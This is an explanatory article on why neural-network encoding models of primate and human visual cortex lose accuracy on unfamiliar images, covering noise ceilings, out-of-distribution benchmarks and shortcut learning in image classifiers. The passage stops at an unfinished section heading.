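# Why neural network models of the brain often fail to transfer: shortcut learning, mapping error and the limits of model-to-brain comparison

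## How does a neural network come to predict a brain response?

An encoding model of vision is a computer program that takes an image and predicts how strongly some part of a brain will respond to it. Since about 2014, the most accurate encoding models have used artificial neural networks trained to sort photographs into categories such as dogs, chairs and cars. The networks learned from labelled pictures, not brain recordings, but a weighted sum of their internal signals can predict how strongly a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex will fire in response to a picture that was not used to build the model.

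These predictions are usually accurate for pictures similar to those used to build the model, but often get much worse for other kinds of pictures. This matters because many neuroscientists want more from the networks than predictions. Kar and DiCarlo (2023), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, call adapted versions of them the leading scientific hypotheses about how the primate brain recognises objects. How much a failure on unfamiliar pictures damages such a hypothesis depends on the cause of the failure, and finding that cause requires knowing how the prediction is made.

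### The ventral stream and how researchers record from it

Visual signals travel from the eye to the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain, then to neighbouring area V2, where they split into two routes. The dorsal stream runs up into the parietal lobe and specialises in motion and spatial relations. The ventral stream runs through area V4 into the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and specialises in objects. The effects of brain damage support this division. Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *STSBENCH* that injuries to ventral areas impair the ability to identify objects, while injuries to dorsal areas mostly cause spatial problems.

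Neurons' preferences grow more complex along the ventral stream. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the earlier physiology: V1 neurons behave much like edge detectors, whereas the joint activity of many IT neurons is enough to identify an object even when its position, size or pose changes. V4 is intermediate in both respects.

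Most of the detailed recordings come from rhesus macaques. Kar and DiCarlo defend this choice, arguing that macaques recognise objects about as well as people do, that their visual areas have counterparts in the human brain, and that experimenters can record from them in finer detail than is feasible in humans.

Those recordings use microelectrodes, thin contacts that pick up voltage changes in the surrounding tissue. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, filtered the voltage trace and counted each crossing of a threshold as a spike, the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals. Such a count pools the spikes of several neurons near the contact, though further processing can sometimes assign them to single cells. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen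 that accompany neural activity. It works from outside the skull, in people as well as animals, and records from small blocks of tissue called voxels, often about two millimetres across. fMRI covers the whole brain but in less detail, because each voxel averages over a great many neurons and the blood signal is slow. An encoding model treats a single neuron, an electrode and a voxel in the same way, and "recorded site" will mean any of them.

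### From image to predicted response

Researchers first record brain responses to a set of images. Yamins and colleagues showed 5,760 images for 100 milliseconds each to two macaques that held their gaze still, and counted the spikes at each recording site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appeared. Because responses to the same image vary, experimenters show each image repeatedly, often around 50 times in this line of work, and average the responses to get one number per site per image. Human fMRI experiments follow the same plan but take longer. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) showed four people 185 images at least 20 times each, which took about ten hours of scanning per person.

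The researchers then run the same images through the network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives from the layer below into a new list of numbers, called its activations. The researchers keep the network's trained parameters fixed and use the activations as features of the image. A network used this way is called the backbone.

Researchers next choose which layer of the network to use. An early layer usually suits V1 and a late one suits IT. For *Brain-Score*, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) tried a range of layers for each brain region and reported the best layer's score. This slightly inflates a network's score, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Ratan Murty and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the layer for a region on data from the same region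 in the opposite hemisphere. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, choose it using only the fitting images.

What remains is the link between features and site, the mapping. Write $z_1(x), \dots, z_p(x)$ for the features of image $x$ at the chosen layer. The predicted response of a site is

$$\hat{y}(x) = w_1 z_1(x) + w_2 z_2(x) + \dots + w_p z_p(x) + b$$

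where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ belong to that site alone. Take an invented site and an invented layer with only three features. If the weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 and the constant is 0.4, an image with feature values 2, 1 and 3 gets the prediction 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.8. The next site along uses the same three features with weights of its own.

A regression finds the weights that bring predictions closest to measurements on the fitting images, usually with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). Some constraint of this kind is necessary because real layers have so many features. Gokce and colleagues compress a layer's features to 30,000 numbers, and one of their datasets has 2,880 fitting images, so the regression must set about ten weights per image.

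Ratan Murty and colleagues reason that a network's features may resemble the brain's without matching them one for one, so the comparison has to allow some re-mixing of those features. But a very flexible mapping could itself compute what the backbone lacks. Gokce and colleagues use a linear mapping to measure what the backbone already makes available in a simple form. Even a linear mapping has thousands of free weights per site, so the prediction depends on those weights as well as on the network.

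Finally, to test the model, the researchers keep all its weights fixed, use it to predict the site's responses to images not used in the regression, and compare the predictions with the measured responses.

### Noise and the score

Researchers usually measure agreement by the correlation $r$ between predicted and measured responses across the held-out images, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. In practice no model can reach 1, because the same image evokes a somewhat different response each time and a model given only the image cannot predict these differences. The best score any model could reach, given this variation, is called the noise ceiling.

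Researchers estimate it from the repeats. They divide the showings of each image at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across images. Each half contains only half the data, so they apply the Spearman-Brown correction, which turns a correlation $h$ between halves into an estimate for the full data, $2h/(1+h)$. The corrected figure is the split-half reliability, $r_{\text{cons}}$. Madan and colleagues then score a site by

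$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{pred}}^2}{r_{\text{cons}}^2}$$

with $r_{\text{pred}}$ the correlation between prediction and measurement.

Suppose an experimenter shows each picture to our site 40 times, and the average responses from the two halves of the trials correlate at 0.6. The reliability is then 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. If the model's predictions correlate with the measured averages at 0.6, the score is 0.6²/0.75² = 0.64.

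The score of 64 per cent overstates how well the model does relative to a perfect one. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, which applies similar models to hearing, explains that a comparison between two sets of recordings has noise on both sides, while a comparison between a model and a recording has noise on only one. The ceiling for the correlation is therefore the square root of the reliability, here about 0.87. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* derives an equivalent ceiling for voxels, the square root of the ratio of the true response's variance to the measured response's variance. With this ceiling, our site scores 0.36/0.75 = 0.48, and a perfect model scores exactly 1. Under the formula with the squared reliability, a perfect model would score 1.33, and the excess grows as the site gets noisier.

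Both conventions are in use, so anyone comparing scores from different papers has to check the formula first. Comparing two scores for the same site is safer because the ceiling cancels out of their ratio if it is the same for both.

How much noise there is to correct for depends heavily on the method. Gokce and colleagues work with eight public datasets, of which five come from electrodes or fMRI:

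| Recording | Images | Images for fitting / testing | Showings per image, fitting / testing | Average noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 and V2, spikes | Synthetic textures | 121 / 14 | 20 / 20 | 0.88 |
| Macaque V4 and IT, spikes | Rendered objects on natural backgrounds | 2,880 / 320 | 50 / 50 | 0.87 |
| Macaque V1, V4 and IT, spikes | Photographs of objects | 22,248 / 100 | 1 / 30 | 0.98 |
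| Human cortex, fMRI | Photographs of objects | 8,640 / 100 | 1 / 12 | 0.51 |
| Human cortex, fMRI | Natural scenes | about 9,000 / 1,000 per person | 3 / 3 | 0.55 |

In two of these datasets, each fitting image is shown only once. The test responses are averaged over repeated presentations, but the regression learns its weights from noisy single-trial responses. The noise ceiling describes only the test data, so it does not account for noise in the fitting data.

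### How object classifiers became the leading models

The two-stage design, fixed features followed by a linear fit, is older than deep networks. In 2008, Kay and colleagues used it to predict fMRI responses in V1, V2 and V3 from Gabor wavelets, small striped patches that act as edge detectors. *Contrastive Learning to Fine-Tune Feature Extraction Models for the Visual Cortex* (2024) reviews this work. For later visual areas, researchers used labels for the objects and actions in a picture. Neither approach accounted well for the responses of individual neurons in V4 and IT.

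In 2014, Yamins and colleagues generated thousands of small networks and measured how well each could sort pictures into eight categories, such as faces, boats and tables, and how well each predicted the responses of 168 recorded sites in IT. Networks that classified better also tended to predict better. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 among networks with randomly drawn settings and 0.78 among networks that the researchers had optimised for classification without using neural data. They then built a larger, four-layer network that matched human accuracy on the task. Its top layer accounted for 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly double the figure for the best rival model, and the layer below it accounted for 51.7 per cent in V4.

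Yamins and colleagues tested whether IT neurons respond only to categories, in which case any good classifier would predict them. They used a hypothetical observer that knows every category label perfectly. It predicted IT responses above chance but clearly less well than the network, so the network had captured information about the pictures beyond their labels. The network still left about half of the explainable variance unexplained.

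Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) applied the same method to human fMRI in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, fitting regressions from the layers of a network to 25,915 voxels in one person's visual cortex, using 1,750 photographs. In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, which ranked networks by the average of their scores for V4, for IT and for matching the pattern of human errors on a recognition task. The best networks' predictions correlated with responses at IT sites at about 0.6, against a ceiling of 0.82, and at V4 sites at about 0.67, against a ceiling of 0.89. Among networks that scored below 70 per cent on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, Brain-Score rose with accuracy, but above that mark they found no significant relation. Gokce and colleagues have since documented this levelling-off across more than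 600 networks.

### What held-out images test

All of these scores come from images that were not used to fit the regression, so it cannot succeed just by memorising the answers. But the choice of held-out images matters. Experimenters usually set aside a random part of one image set. Madan and colleagues, for instance, hold out a random quarter. The fitting and test images then come from the same distribution, meaning the same mixture of subjects, backgrounds, lighting and styles, so the test is called in-distribution.

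The two halves of such a split can be similar, as with Brain-Score's original images. These 2,560 images show 64 objects pasted in varying positions and poses onto natural backgrounds. Each object appears in 40 images on average, so almost any random split puts every object in both halves.

In one analysis, Yamins and colleagues fitted the regression on half of the objects, or half of the categories, and the model still predicted which of the remaining pictures evoke similar responses in the IT population. This is evidence of transfer, but only across objects rendered by one method in one style. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged the limit and proposed adding photographs, distorted images, artistic renderings and images synthesised to drive neurons.

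An out-of-distribution test holds out images that differ systematically from those used to fit the mapping. Madan and colleagues build such tests from ordinary photographs. For example, they rank the images from a recording session by contrast, fit the mapping on the lower three quarters, and then predict responses to the top quarter, where every image has more contrast than any in the fitting set. They do the same for hue, saturation, intensity and colour temperature, and also run tests that hold out the bottom quarter or a band in the middle.

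### Where the error can enter

If a site responds to faces, and nearly every round thing in a photograph collection is a face, a model that relies on roundness will do well on a random split because round things in the test pictures are also usually faces. But when the monkey sees clocks and dinner plates, the model will wrongly predict strong responses.

The problem may be in the backbone. If the network never learned a feature for the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, no weighting of its features can distinguish a face from a plate.

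The problem may instead lie in the mapping. The network may have a good face feature as well as its roundness feature, but the two rise and fall together across the images used for fitting, and the regression, which has far more weights than images, gives some weight to both.

The fault may also lie in the stimuli and the test. If the image collection contains no plates, the regression cannot learn the difference between clocks and plates, and a random split cannot reveal the problem. In practice this fault often occurs together with a fault in the mapping, since better pictures would have led to better weights. The new images can also lower the score by themselves. If the site barely responds to any clock or plate, its measured responses to them differ mostly because of noise, and the correlation falls even when the individual predictions are no less accurate than before.

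## How much accuracy is lost on images unlike the training images?

The most systematic measurements of this loss in monkeys come from MacaqueITBench, a dataset that Madan and colleagues built for the purpose. It contains the responses of seven macaques, recorded over 109 sessions, to 8,233 photographs of household objects, people and animals, each shown for 83 milliseconds. Most of the 640 electrodes were in the central and front parts of IT, and the rest were in V2 and V4.

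### Photographs with unusual colours or contrast

Each session has 15 splits, each with its own regression. The splits apply the high, low and middle hold-outs already described to hue, saturation (how vivid the colours are), intensity (brightness), colour temperature (how warm or cool the picture looks) and contrast. The middle band runs from the 42.5th to the 62.5th percentile, so the fitting set has images on both sides of the gap and the model need not extrapolate beyond their range. The high and low hold-outs leave as many fitting images as the random in-distribution split, so a smaller fitting set cannot explain a lower score.

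Madan and colleagues ran these tests with eight pre-trained networks. For each result, they divided the squared correlation on the unusual images by the squared correlation on the random quarter, so a ratio of 1 would mean no loss. In the high hold-outs, the highest ratio was 0.66, on images with high colour temperature, for CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. The lowest was 0.2, on highly saturated images, for a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer classifier, had a ratio of 0.33 on images with high hue values. Every network lost accuracy on every property, whether the features came from its next-to-last layer or an intermediate one. Every network also lost accuracy in the low hold-outs.

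The ratios compare squared correlations, so the loss looks smaller when expressed as a correlation. A ratio of 0.2 means a correlation about 45 per cent as large, because the square root of 0.2 is about 0.45. If a model's predictions correlate with a site's responses at 0.6 on ordinary images, the correlation would be about 0.27 on the highly saturated ones. A ratio of 0.66 would leave a correlation of 0.49.

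A shift that looks large to a person can reduce a model's accuracy only a little. *DNN-based encoding models for the visual cortex fail to generalize* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier analysis of 49 sessions with ResNet-18 that held out a random set of object categories and, in separate tests, the top 15 per cent of images by hue, contrast or intensity. The model kept 0.84 of its accuracy on the new categories, but 0.46 on hue, 0.44 on contrast and only 0.2 on intensity. One likely reason for the smaller loss on new categories is that removing categories at random leaves similar ones in the fitting set. A regression fitted without wine glasses, for example, may still have been fitted to beer mugs and vases.

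Madan and colleagues also found that the ranking of the networks by neural predictivity changed drastically from one shift to another. The best network on a random split may therefore not be the best on vivid images, and a different one may be best on dark images.

### Measuring how unfamiliar the images are

If the loss grows with the difference between fitting and test images, a measure of that difference could warn researchers when to distrust a model. Madan and colleagues tried three, all computed from a pre-trained network's features. The most successful takes each test image and finds the fitting image closest to it, then averages these smallest distances over the test set. Closeness here means cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of feature values $u$ and $v$ and ignores their overall size:

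$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose a layer has three features and a fitting image has the values 2, 1 and 3. A test image with the values 4, 2 and 6 has the same proportions, so its cosine distance from the fitting image is 0. A test image with the values 3, 0 and 0 is at a distance of 0.47.

To check the measure, Madan and colleagues picked a random image in each session and sorted the others by their distance from it. They used the closest 80 per cent for fitting and for the in-distribution test. They discarded the next 10 per cent to leave a gap, then used the 90th to 95th percentiles as a near test and everything beyond as a far test. Accuracy fell from the in-distribution test to the near test, and fell again on the far test. The Spearman rank correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.49 across all sessions and −0.45 across the 15 splits by colour, brightness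 and contrast.

Both alternatives did worse. One, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two whole sets of feature vectors, and the other depends on how well a classifier can tell fitting images from test images. The closest-image measure may do better because a regression is most reliable on images similar to some it was fitted to, however varied the rest are. But a rank correlation of −0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. Differences between monkeys, electrodes and sessions must explain some of the rest. The smaller analysis of 49 sessions gave a stronger correlation of −0.76. The distance can flag images on which a model will probably do badly, but it does not reliably predict how badly the model will do.

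### Synthetic patterns in monkey V4

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, tested a larger change than unusual colours in photographs, using published recordings from area V4 of three macaques. They used 640 greyscale pictures of 64 computer-rendered objects on natural backgrounds for fitting, and abstract patterns of curves and textures with no nameable objects for testing. Other researchers had made these patterns by fitting an encoding model, based on the early image classifier AlexNet, to each recording site and then searching for pixels that the model predicted would excite the site strongly. For some patterns, they also tried to keep neighbouring sites quiet.

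Ren and Bashivan built encoding models from 38 networks and scored them by plain correlation, without dividing by a noise ceiling. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on held-out natural images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic images, so the best score on synthetic images was below the worst on natural ones. The typical scores were 0.78 on natural images and 0.49 on synthetic ones. The ratio of their squares, synthetic to natural, is 0.39, which falls inside the range that Madan and colleagues found for photographs.

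Prediction accuracy fell much more at some sites than at others. With ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, the correlation between predicted and actual responses to natural images was above 0.6 at 85 per cent of sites and below 0.4 at none. For synthetic images, it was above 0.6 at only 38 per cent of sites and below 0.4 at 40 per cent. Other networks mostly did badly at the same sites, and the ranking of sites from easy to hard to predict correlated across networks at 0.94 for natural images and 0.76 for synthetic ones. The gap between natural and synthetic images was smaller in one of the three monkeys. Ren and Bashivan suggest this may be because its recorded neurons respond to parts of the visual field further from the centre of gaze, or because many of its synthetic images filled less of the picture.

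They then did the reverse and fitted the regression on synthetic images. This model predicted responses to other synthetic images better than the model fitted on natural images had, but it had almost no success on natural ones. ResNet-50's features can therefore predict responses to either kind of image fairly well, but the weights that work for one kind do not work for the other.

#### Matching one brain area to several layers

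Neurons in one brain area might correspond to different model layers, so Ren and Bashivan tested whether the usual practice of using one layer for the whole area causes some of the loss. When they chose the best layer separately for each site, the score on natural images rose from 0.768 to 0.78, a small but consistent gain. On synthetic images it rose from 0.479 to 0.487, which could easily be chance (p = 0.28). A few sites gained as much as 0.4, but the overall gap between natural and synthetic images barely changed.

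On natural images, the first layer predicted many sites almost as well as the best layer. Later layers often did about as well on natural images and much better on synthetic ones. In ResNet-50, the best layer for synthetic images was therefore on average 1.29 layers later than the best layer for natural images. Testing on a random split of natural images gives little reason to prefer one of these layers, yet the choice can greatly affect how well the model transfers.

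#### Which networks lose less

Ren and Bashivan found no significant correlation between networks' accuracy at recognising objects and their neural predictivity, on either natural or synthetic images. They had expected networks good at recognising objects in unfamiliar forms to also give encoding models that transfer. They scored 33 of the networks on ImageNet and on four harder tests: artistic renditions, photographs selected because they mislead a standard classifier, sketches, and photographs degraded by noise, blur or simulated weather. The correlation closest to significance was between ImageNet accuracy and neural predictivity on synthetic images (p = 0.07).

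Other properties of the networks did make a difference:

| Change to the network | Natural images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| More layers (18, 50, 101) | Better, with most of the gain by 50 layers | Better, with most of the gain by 50 layers |
| Twice as many units per layer | Better at 50 layers, no gain at 101 | Better at 50 layers, and a doubled 101-layer network does not beat a doubled 50-layer one |
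| Momentum Contrast, a training method that needs no labels | No significant gain | Substantial gain |
| Adversarial training, on images altered to mislead the network | Better at almost every site | Better at most sites, with large gains at some |
| Training on 400 million captioned pictures, 3.5 billion Instagram pictures or 1.8 million scenes instead of ImageNet | Worse | Worse |

The five networks with the highest synthetic scores were all adversarially trained. Twelve of the 38 networks were trained this way, so this is unlikely to be luck, although all twelve share the ResNet-50 design and are not independent cases. But neural predictivity peaked at moderate strengths of the training alterations and then declined, and a network's resistance to attack did not predict its synthetic score.

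The lack of a link with object recognition may depend on the brain area and on how robustness is measured. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* compares 70 ImageNet-trained networks with human fMRI. It measures robustness by how far a network's accuracy on shifted images exceeds the level predicted from its accuracy on ordinary images. By that measure, networks that are more robust to changed textures also resemble V1 and V2 more closely, for both natural and synthetic stimuli. Ren and Bashivan used raw accuracy and analysed recordings from V4 only, so both results can be true.

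### Gratings, words and noise in human cortex

Models show a similar loss when they predict human brain responses. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains high-resolution 7-tesla fMRI recordings of eight people viewing more than 70,000 photographs of everyday scenes. For *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) scanned the same eight people in one more session, using 284 other images. Most were artificial, including spiral gratings (curved stripes), coloured noise and single words. The rest were natural scenes, some intact and others turned upside down, faded, scrambled, or reduced to line drawings or to pure black and white.

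They fitted a regression from AlexNet's features to the responses to photographs, then tested it on held-out photographs and on the new images. They divided each score by the noise ceiling they had estimated for that image set. The models explained less of the explainable variance on the new images (p = 10⁻⁷), in both lower and higher visual areas.

Accuracy varied widely between kinds of image. With a vision transformer as the backbone, models explained 40.18 per cent of the explainable variance for the upside-down, black-and-white and line-drawn scenes, about as much as for ordinary photographs, but only 13.37 per cent for spiral gratings. As with the held-out object categories in monkeys, a model can predict responses well even to images that look very different to a person from those it was fitted on. For example, a model fitted on photographs can predict the response to a line drawing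 of a street, although the drawing's pixels differ greatly from a photograph's.

Gifford and colleagues also measured distance, but between brain responses instead of images. They placed the responses on a two-dimensional map where similar responses lie close together, and calculated how far each class of new images lay from the photographs. Accuracy fell with distance (Spearman correlation −0.36). This agrees with the result from MacaqueITBench, but unlike distance between image features, distance between brain responses can be calculated only after an experiment.

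Gifford and colleagues used the same map to run a test within ordinary photographs. They divided the responses to photographs into 15 clusters, held out images from the most remote cluster, and fitted the models on the other clusters. Accuracy on the remote photographs fell between that on ordinary held-out photographs and that on the artificial images.

Network rankings also changed in human data. On held-out photographs, AlexNet predicted lower visual areas better than the vision transformer, and the transformer predicted higher areas better, with differences of at most 10 percentage points of explained variance. On the new images, the transformer predicted both better, by up to 25 points. In MacaqueITBench, by contrast, the worst case involved a vision transformer. A network's advantage on one shift is therefore weak evidence that it will do better on another.

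One advantage, that of training without labels, has appeared in more than one study. Gifford and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained with labels and one trained without them, using Momentum Contrast. The two were close on photographs, but the one trained without labels did better on the new images throughout visual cortex. Ren and Bashivan had found the same for V4 in monkeys, measuring spikes instead of blood oxygen and using a different set of synthetic images. Gifford and colleagues suggest that this is because Momentum Contrast trains a network on greyscale and blurred copies of photographs, and these copies look more like artificial test images. If so, the method may succeed partly because it makes the test images less unfamiliar.

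### Films in the Algonauts challenge

The Algonauts Project runs a public competition to predict human brain responses. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025) included in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, but chose the winners only by their out-of-distribution results. The stimuli were films with sound and speech, so the contest tests more than vision, but few comparisons have had so many independent entries.

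Four people each spent nearly 80 hours watching films in a scanner (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025, *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*). Competing teams could train their models on 65 of those hours, about 55 of which were the sitcom *Friends*. A model's score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity over time, averaged over 1,000 brain regions and then over the four people, according to one team's report, *Stacked Regression using Off-the-shelf, Stimulus-tuned and Fine-tuned Neural Networks* (2025). The in-distribution test used another season of *Friends*. The other test used six productions that the teams could not prepare for, including a silent Chaplin comedy, a Japanese animated film and a nature documentary.

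The winner among 262 teams was *TRIBE* (2025), a model that combines features from pictures, sound and text. It scored 0.3195 on *Friends* and 0.2146 on the new films. The squared score on the new films is 0.45 times that on *Friends*, again within the range that Madan and colleagues found in monkeys. The model scored 0.1924 on the cartoon *World of Tomorrow* and 0.1686 on the Chaplin film.

Accuracy fell further in another entry, described in *Probing Multimodal Fusion in the Brain* (Abdollahi, Mansouri Majoumerd and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared two ways of mapping the same visual and auditory features to brain activity, a linear regression and a more flexible neural network. The neural network scored slightly higher on *Friends*, at 0.218 against 0.212, but the linear regression scored higher on the new films, at 0.105 against 0.098, and did so for all four people. Abdollahi and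 colleagues conclude that the neural network had overfitted to the style of *Friends*. Scores on individual films ranged from 0.137 for *Pulp Fiction* to 0.058 for Chaplin.

In both tests, the difference between the two versions was tiny compared with the accuracy both lost. *Brittle Brain Encoding* (Harel, 2025) found the same with levels of a game: models built on different networks performed alike on the levels used for fitting, and none generalised to new ones. The drop was generally larger than the differences between models. One model trained on recordings from many mice does transfer to new kinds of stimuli, so a loss of this size is not inevitable, but it is the usual result when researchers fit a regression to a fixed network.

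### Can the test images lower the score by themselves?

A correlation depends on how widely the responses vary as well as on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose that a site's true response to an image is the model's prediction plus an independent error, and write $V$ for the variance of the predictions across the test images and $M$ for the variance of the error. After a perfect correction for measurement noise, the squared correlation is

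$$\frac{V}{V+M}$$

If $V$ is 3 and $M$ is 1, the score is 0.75. If the new images evoke more similar responses, so that $V$ falls to 1 while the errors stay the same size, the score falls to 0.5, a ratio of 0.67, although no prediction has become less accurate. Dividing by the noise ceiling does not correct this drop, because the ceiling accounts for noise in the recording and not for a narrower range of true responses.

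Such narrowing could account for the mildest losses but is much less likely to explain the worst. To bring the ratio down to 0.2 in this example, $V$ would have to shrink to about a seventeenth of its original value, leaving predicted responses spread over about a quarter of their original range. A set of vivid photographs of varied objects probably does not reduce the differences between responses that much.

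Measurement noise is a separate problem, and researchers have guarded against it to different degrees. Madan and colleagues do not say whether they re-estimated each site's noise ceiling for each group of unusual images. If they used a single ceiling per site, it cancels out of the ratio, and any extra noise in the responses to the unusual images counts as a failure of the model. Extra noise is most likely for low-contrast images, because weak stimuli tend to evoke weak responses. But the models also lost accuracy on the highest-contrast images, where weak responses are unlikely to be the problem.

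Ren and Bashivan kept only sites whose responses were consistent across repeated showings, with a cut-off of 0.7. A perfect model could reach a correlation of at least about 0.84 at a site that barely passed, so noise alone cannot explain why 40 per cent of the sites fell below 0.4. Their reversed fit, a regression fitted on synthetic images, is even stronger evidence. It predicted the responses to other synthetic images well, so these responses must vary enough, and reliably enough, for a model to score well on them.

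The synthetic images may overstate the loss on unfamiliar images in general because of how they were chosen. The search picked patterns for which a model built on AlexNet predicted extreme responses. Some of those predictions will have been extreme because the model was wrong, and the search tends to select such errors. Other networks that share AlexNet's mistakes would then do worse on these patterns than on equally unusual patterns picked without a model.

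Gifford and colleagues had the most thorough controls. They estimated the ceilings for photographs and new images separately. The new images gave the cleaner signal, with the stimulus accounting for 36 to 80 per cent of the variance in single trials, against 20 to 60 per cent for the photographs. Accuracy was also lower on the new images with every other network and regression method they tried. Because responses recorded on the same day share accidental features that a regression can use, the researchers also fitted and tested on photographs from different sessions. This lowered the score on photographs by 6.5 percentage points but hardly changed the score on the new images. A comparison that ignores sessions therefore exaggerates the loss, but correcting for them does not remove it.

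In Gifford and colleagues' data, the new session still differed from the earlier ones in timing and task. It showed each image for two seconds instead of three and gave people different tasks. A uniform change in the strength of responses doesn't affect correlation, so using correlation removes one effect of the timing, but a change of task could also alter the pattern of responses. Simple patterns drive early visual areas much more than later ones, so Gifford and colleagues trust their results most for V1 to V4.

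The Algonauts scores are the least protected against noise because they are plain correlations with no correction for it. The Chaplin film is silent, so it gives the auditory cortex little to respond to, but the whole-brain average still includes those regions. Its low score may therefore partly reflect a lack of signal to predict.

### What the drop leaves open

Noise and narrow ranges explain some of the loss, but a substantial part remains even with the best controls. The size of that part does not show its cause. Gifford and colleagues point out that their scores reflect the network and the regression together. Madan and colleagues note that their pictures were ordinary photographs, of a kind that was probably in the training data of networks such as CLIP. The held-out images would then be new to the regression but not to the network, so the mapping may be the cause. But the network may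 be too, since it can be trained on millions of vivid photographs and still lack a feature that some IT neuron uses.

The reversed fit in V4 is just as ambiguous. ResNet-50 may contain the features that a V4 site responds to, but many sets of weights may predict the natural images about equally well, so the regression picks a wrong one that fails on the synthetic images. Or the network may lack those features, and the regression may build one substitute for natural images and a different one for synthetic images. In both cases the model would predict well within each kind of image but fail when fitted on one kind and tested on the other.

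## What shortcuts do the networks learn, and do they reach the brain predictions?

Predictions may get worse on unfamiliar images partly because of what the network learned from its training photographs. A network can sort photographs correctly by using features that have little to do with the objects in them. If the regression then uses those features to predict a site's response, the prediction will be good only while the photographs stay similar.

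### Grass instead of cows

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In one example, a network recognises cows on grassland but not on a beach. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can label them correctly by detecting the grass.

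Suppose 95 per cent of the cow pictures in a collection show grass, and only 5 per cent of the other pictures do. A network that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass will be right 95 per cent of the time, and it will do about as well on a random held-out part of the collection. But it will be wrong on every picture of a cow at the seaside with no grass in view. The held-out test cannot reveal that the network relies on grass, because detecting grass and detecting cows give the same answer for nearly every picture.

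Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the label. During training, shape, position and the number of white pixels all predicted the label, and nothing in the images marked shape as the intended clue. Geirhos and colleagues add that much larger datasets still contain such biases, and that some shortcuts are very fine patterns that people can barely see.

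The best-known example of a shortcut is texture. Given a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a standard network labels it an elephant. Researchers dispute how far this generalises. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to tests that make two cues conflict. They suppressed shape, texture or colour in the images instead, and measured how much worse people and networks performed. Convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet, relied mostly on local shape. Newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance substantially.

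Even a network that relies on texture may predict the brain well, because visual cortex responds to texture too. Zhivago and Arun (2014), in *Texture discriminability in monkey inferotemporal cortex predicts human texture perception*, found that textures people easily tell apart also evoke distinct patterns of activity in monkey IT. Using fMRI, Echavarria, Nasr and Tootell (2016), in *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, showed that the fusiform face area (FFA), a human region that responds strongly to faces, also responds more to smooth surfaces than to textured ones, and more to faces without freckles than to the same faces with them. It may therefore be correct for a regression to give weight to a texture feature. In an encoding model, that weight is misleading only if the site responds to something that tends to accompany the texture and not to the texture itself.

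### Why training favours such features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) showed that how well a feature predicts the label only partly determines whether a network relies on it. The paper distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

They built artificial data in which each example had two hidden numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. The sign of each number indicated which of two classes the example belonged to, but not perfectly. They spread both numbers over 100 input values:

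$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of equal length, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature shows up in the input. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut easier to find but no more informative.

When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one, the shortcut. With enough amplification, they relied on it more than the best possible classifier for the same data would, even when it was the less accurate feature. Hermann and colleagues found this bias, for example, with a shortcut that was right 85 per cent of the time and amplified 64-fold relative to the core feature. The shortcut's real usefulness cannot explain the bias, because the best possible classifier already takes that into account. The bias grew with the number of layers. Purely linear models had little of it, but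 a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The researchers also derived this difference mathematically for two-layer networks, using simplifying approximations.

They then represented the two features as the colours of a circle and a square in an image. ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than objects do, which may be why networks learn to identify cows by the grass behind them, even though the cow itself is a better clue.

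### Does the mapping filter the shortcuts out?

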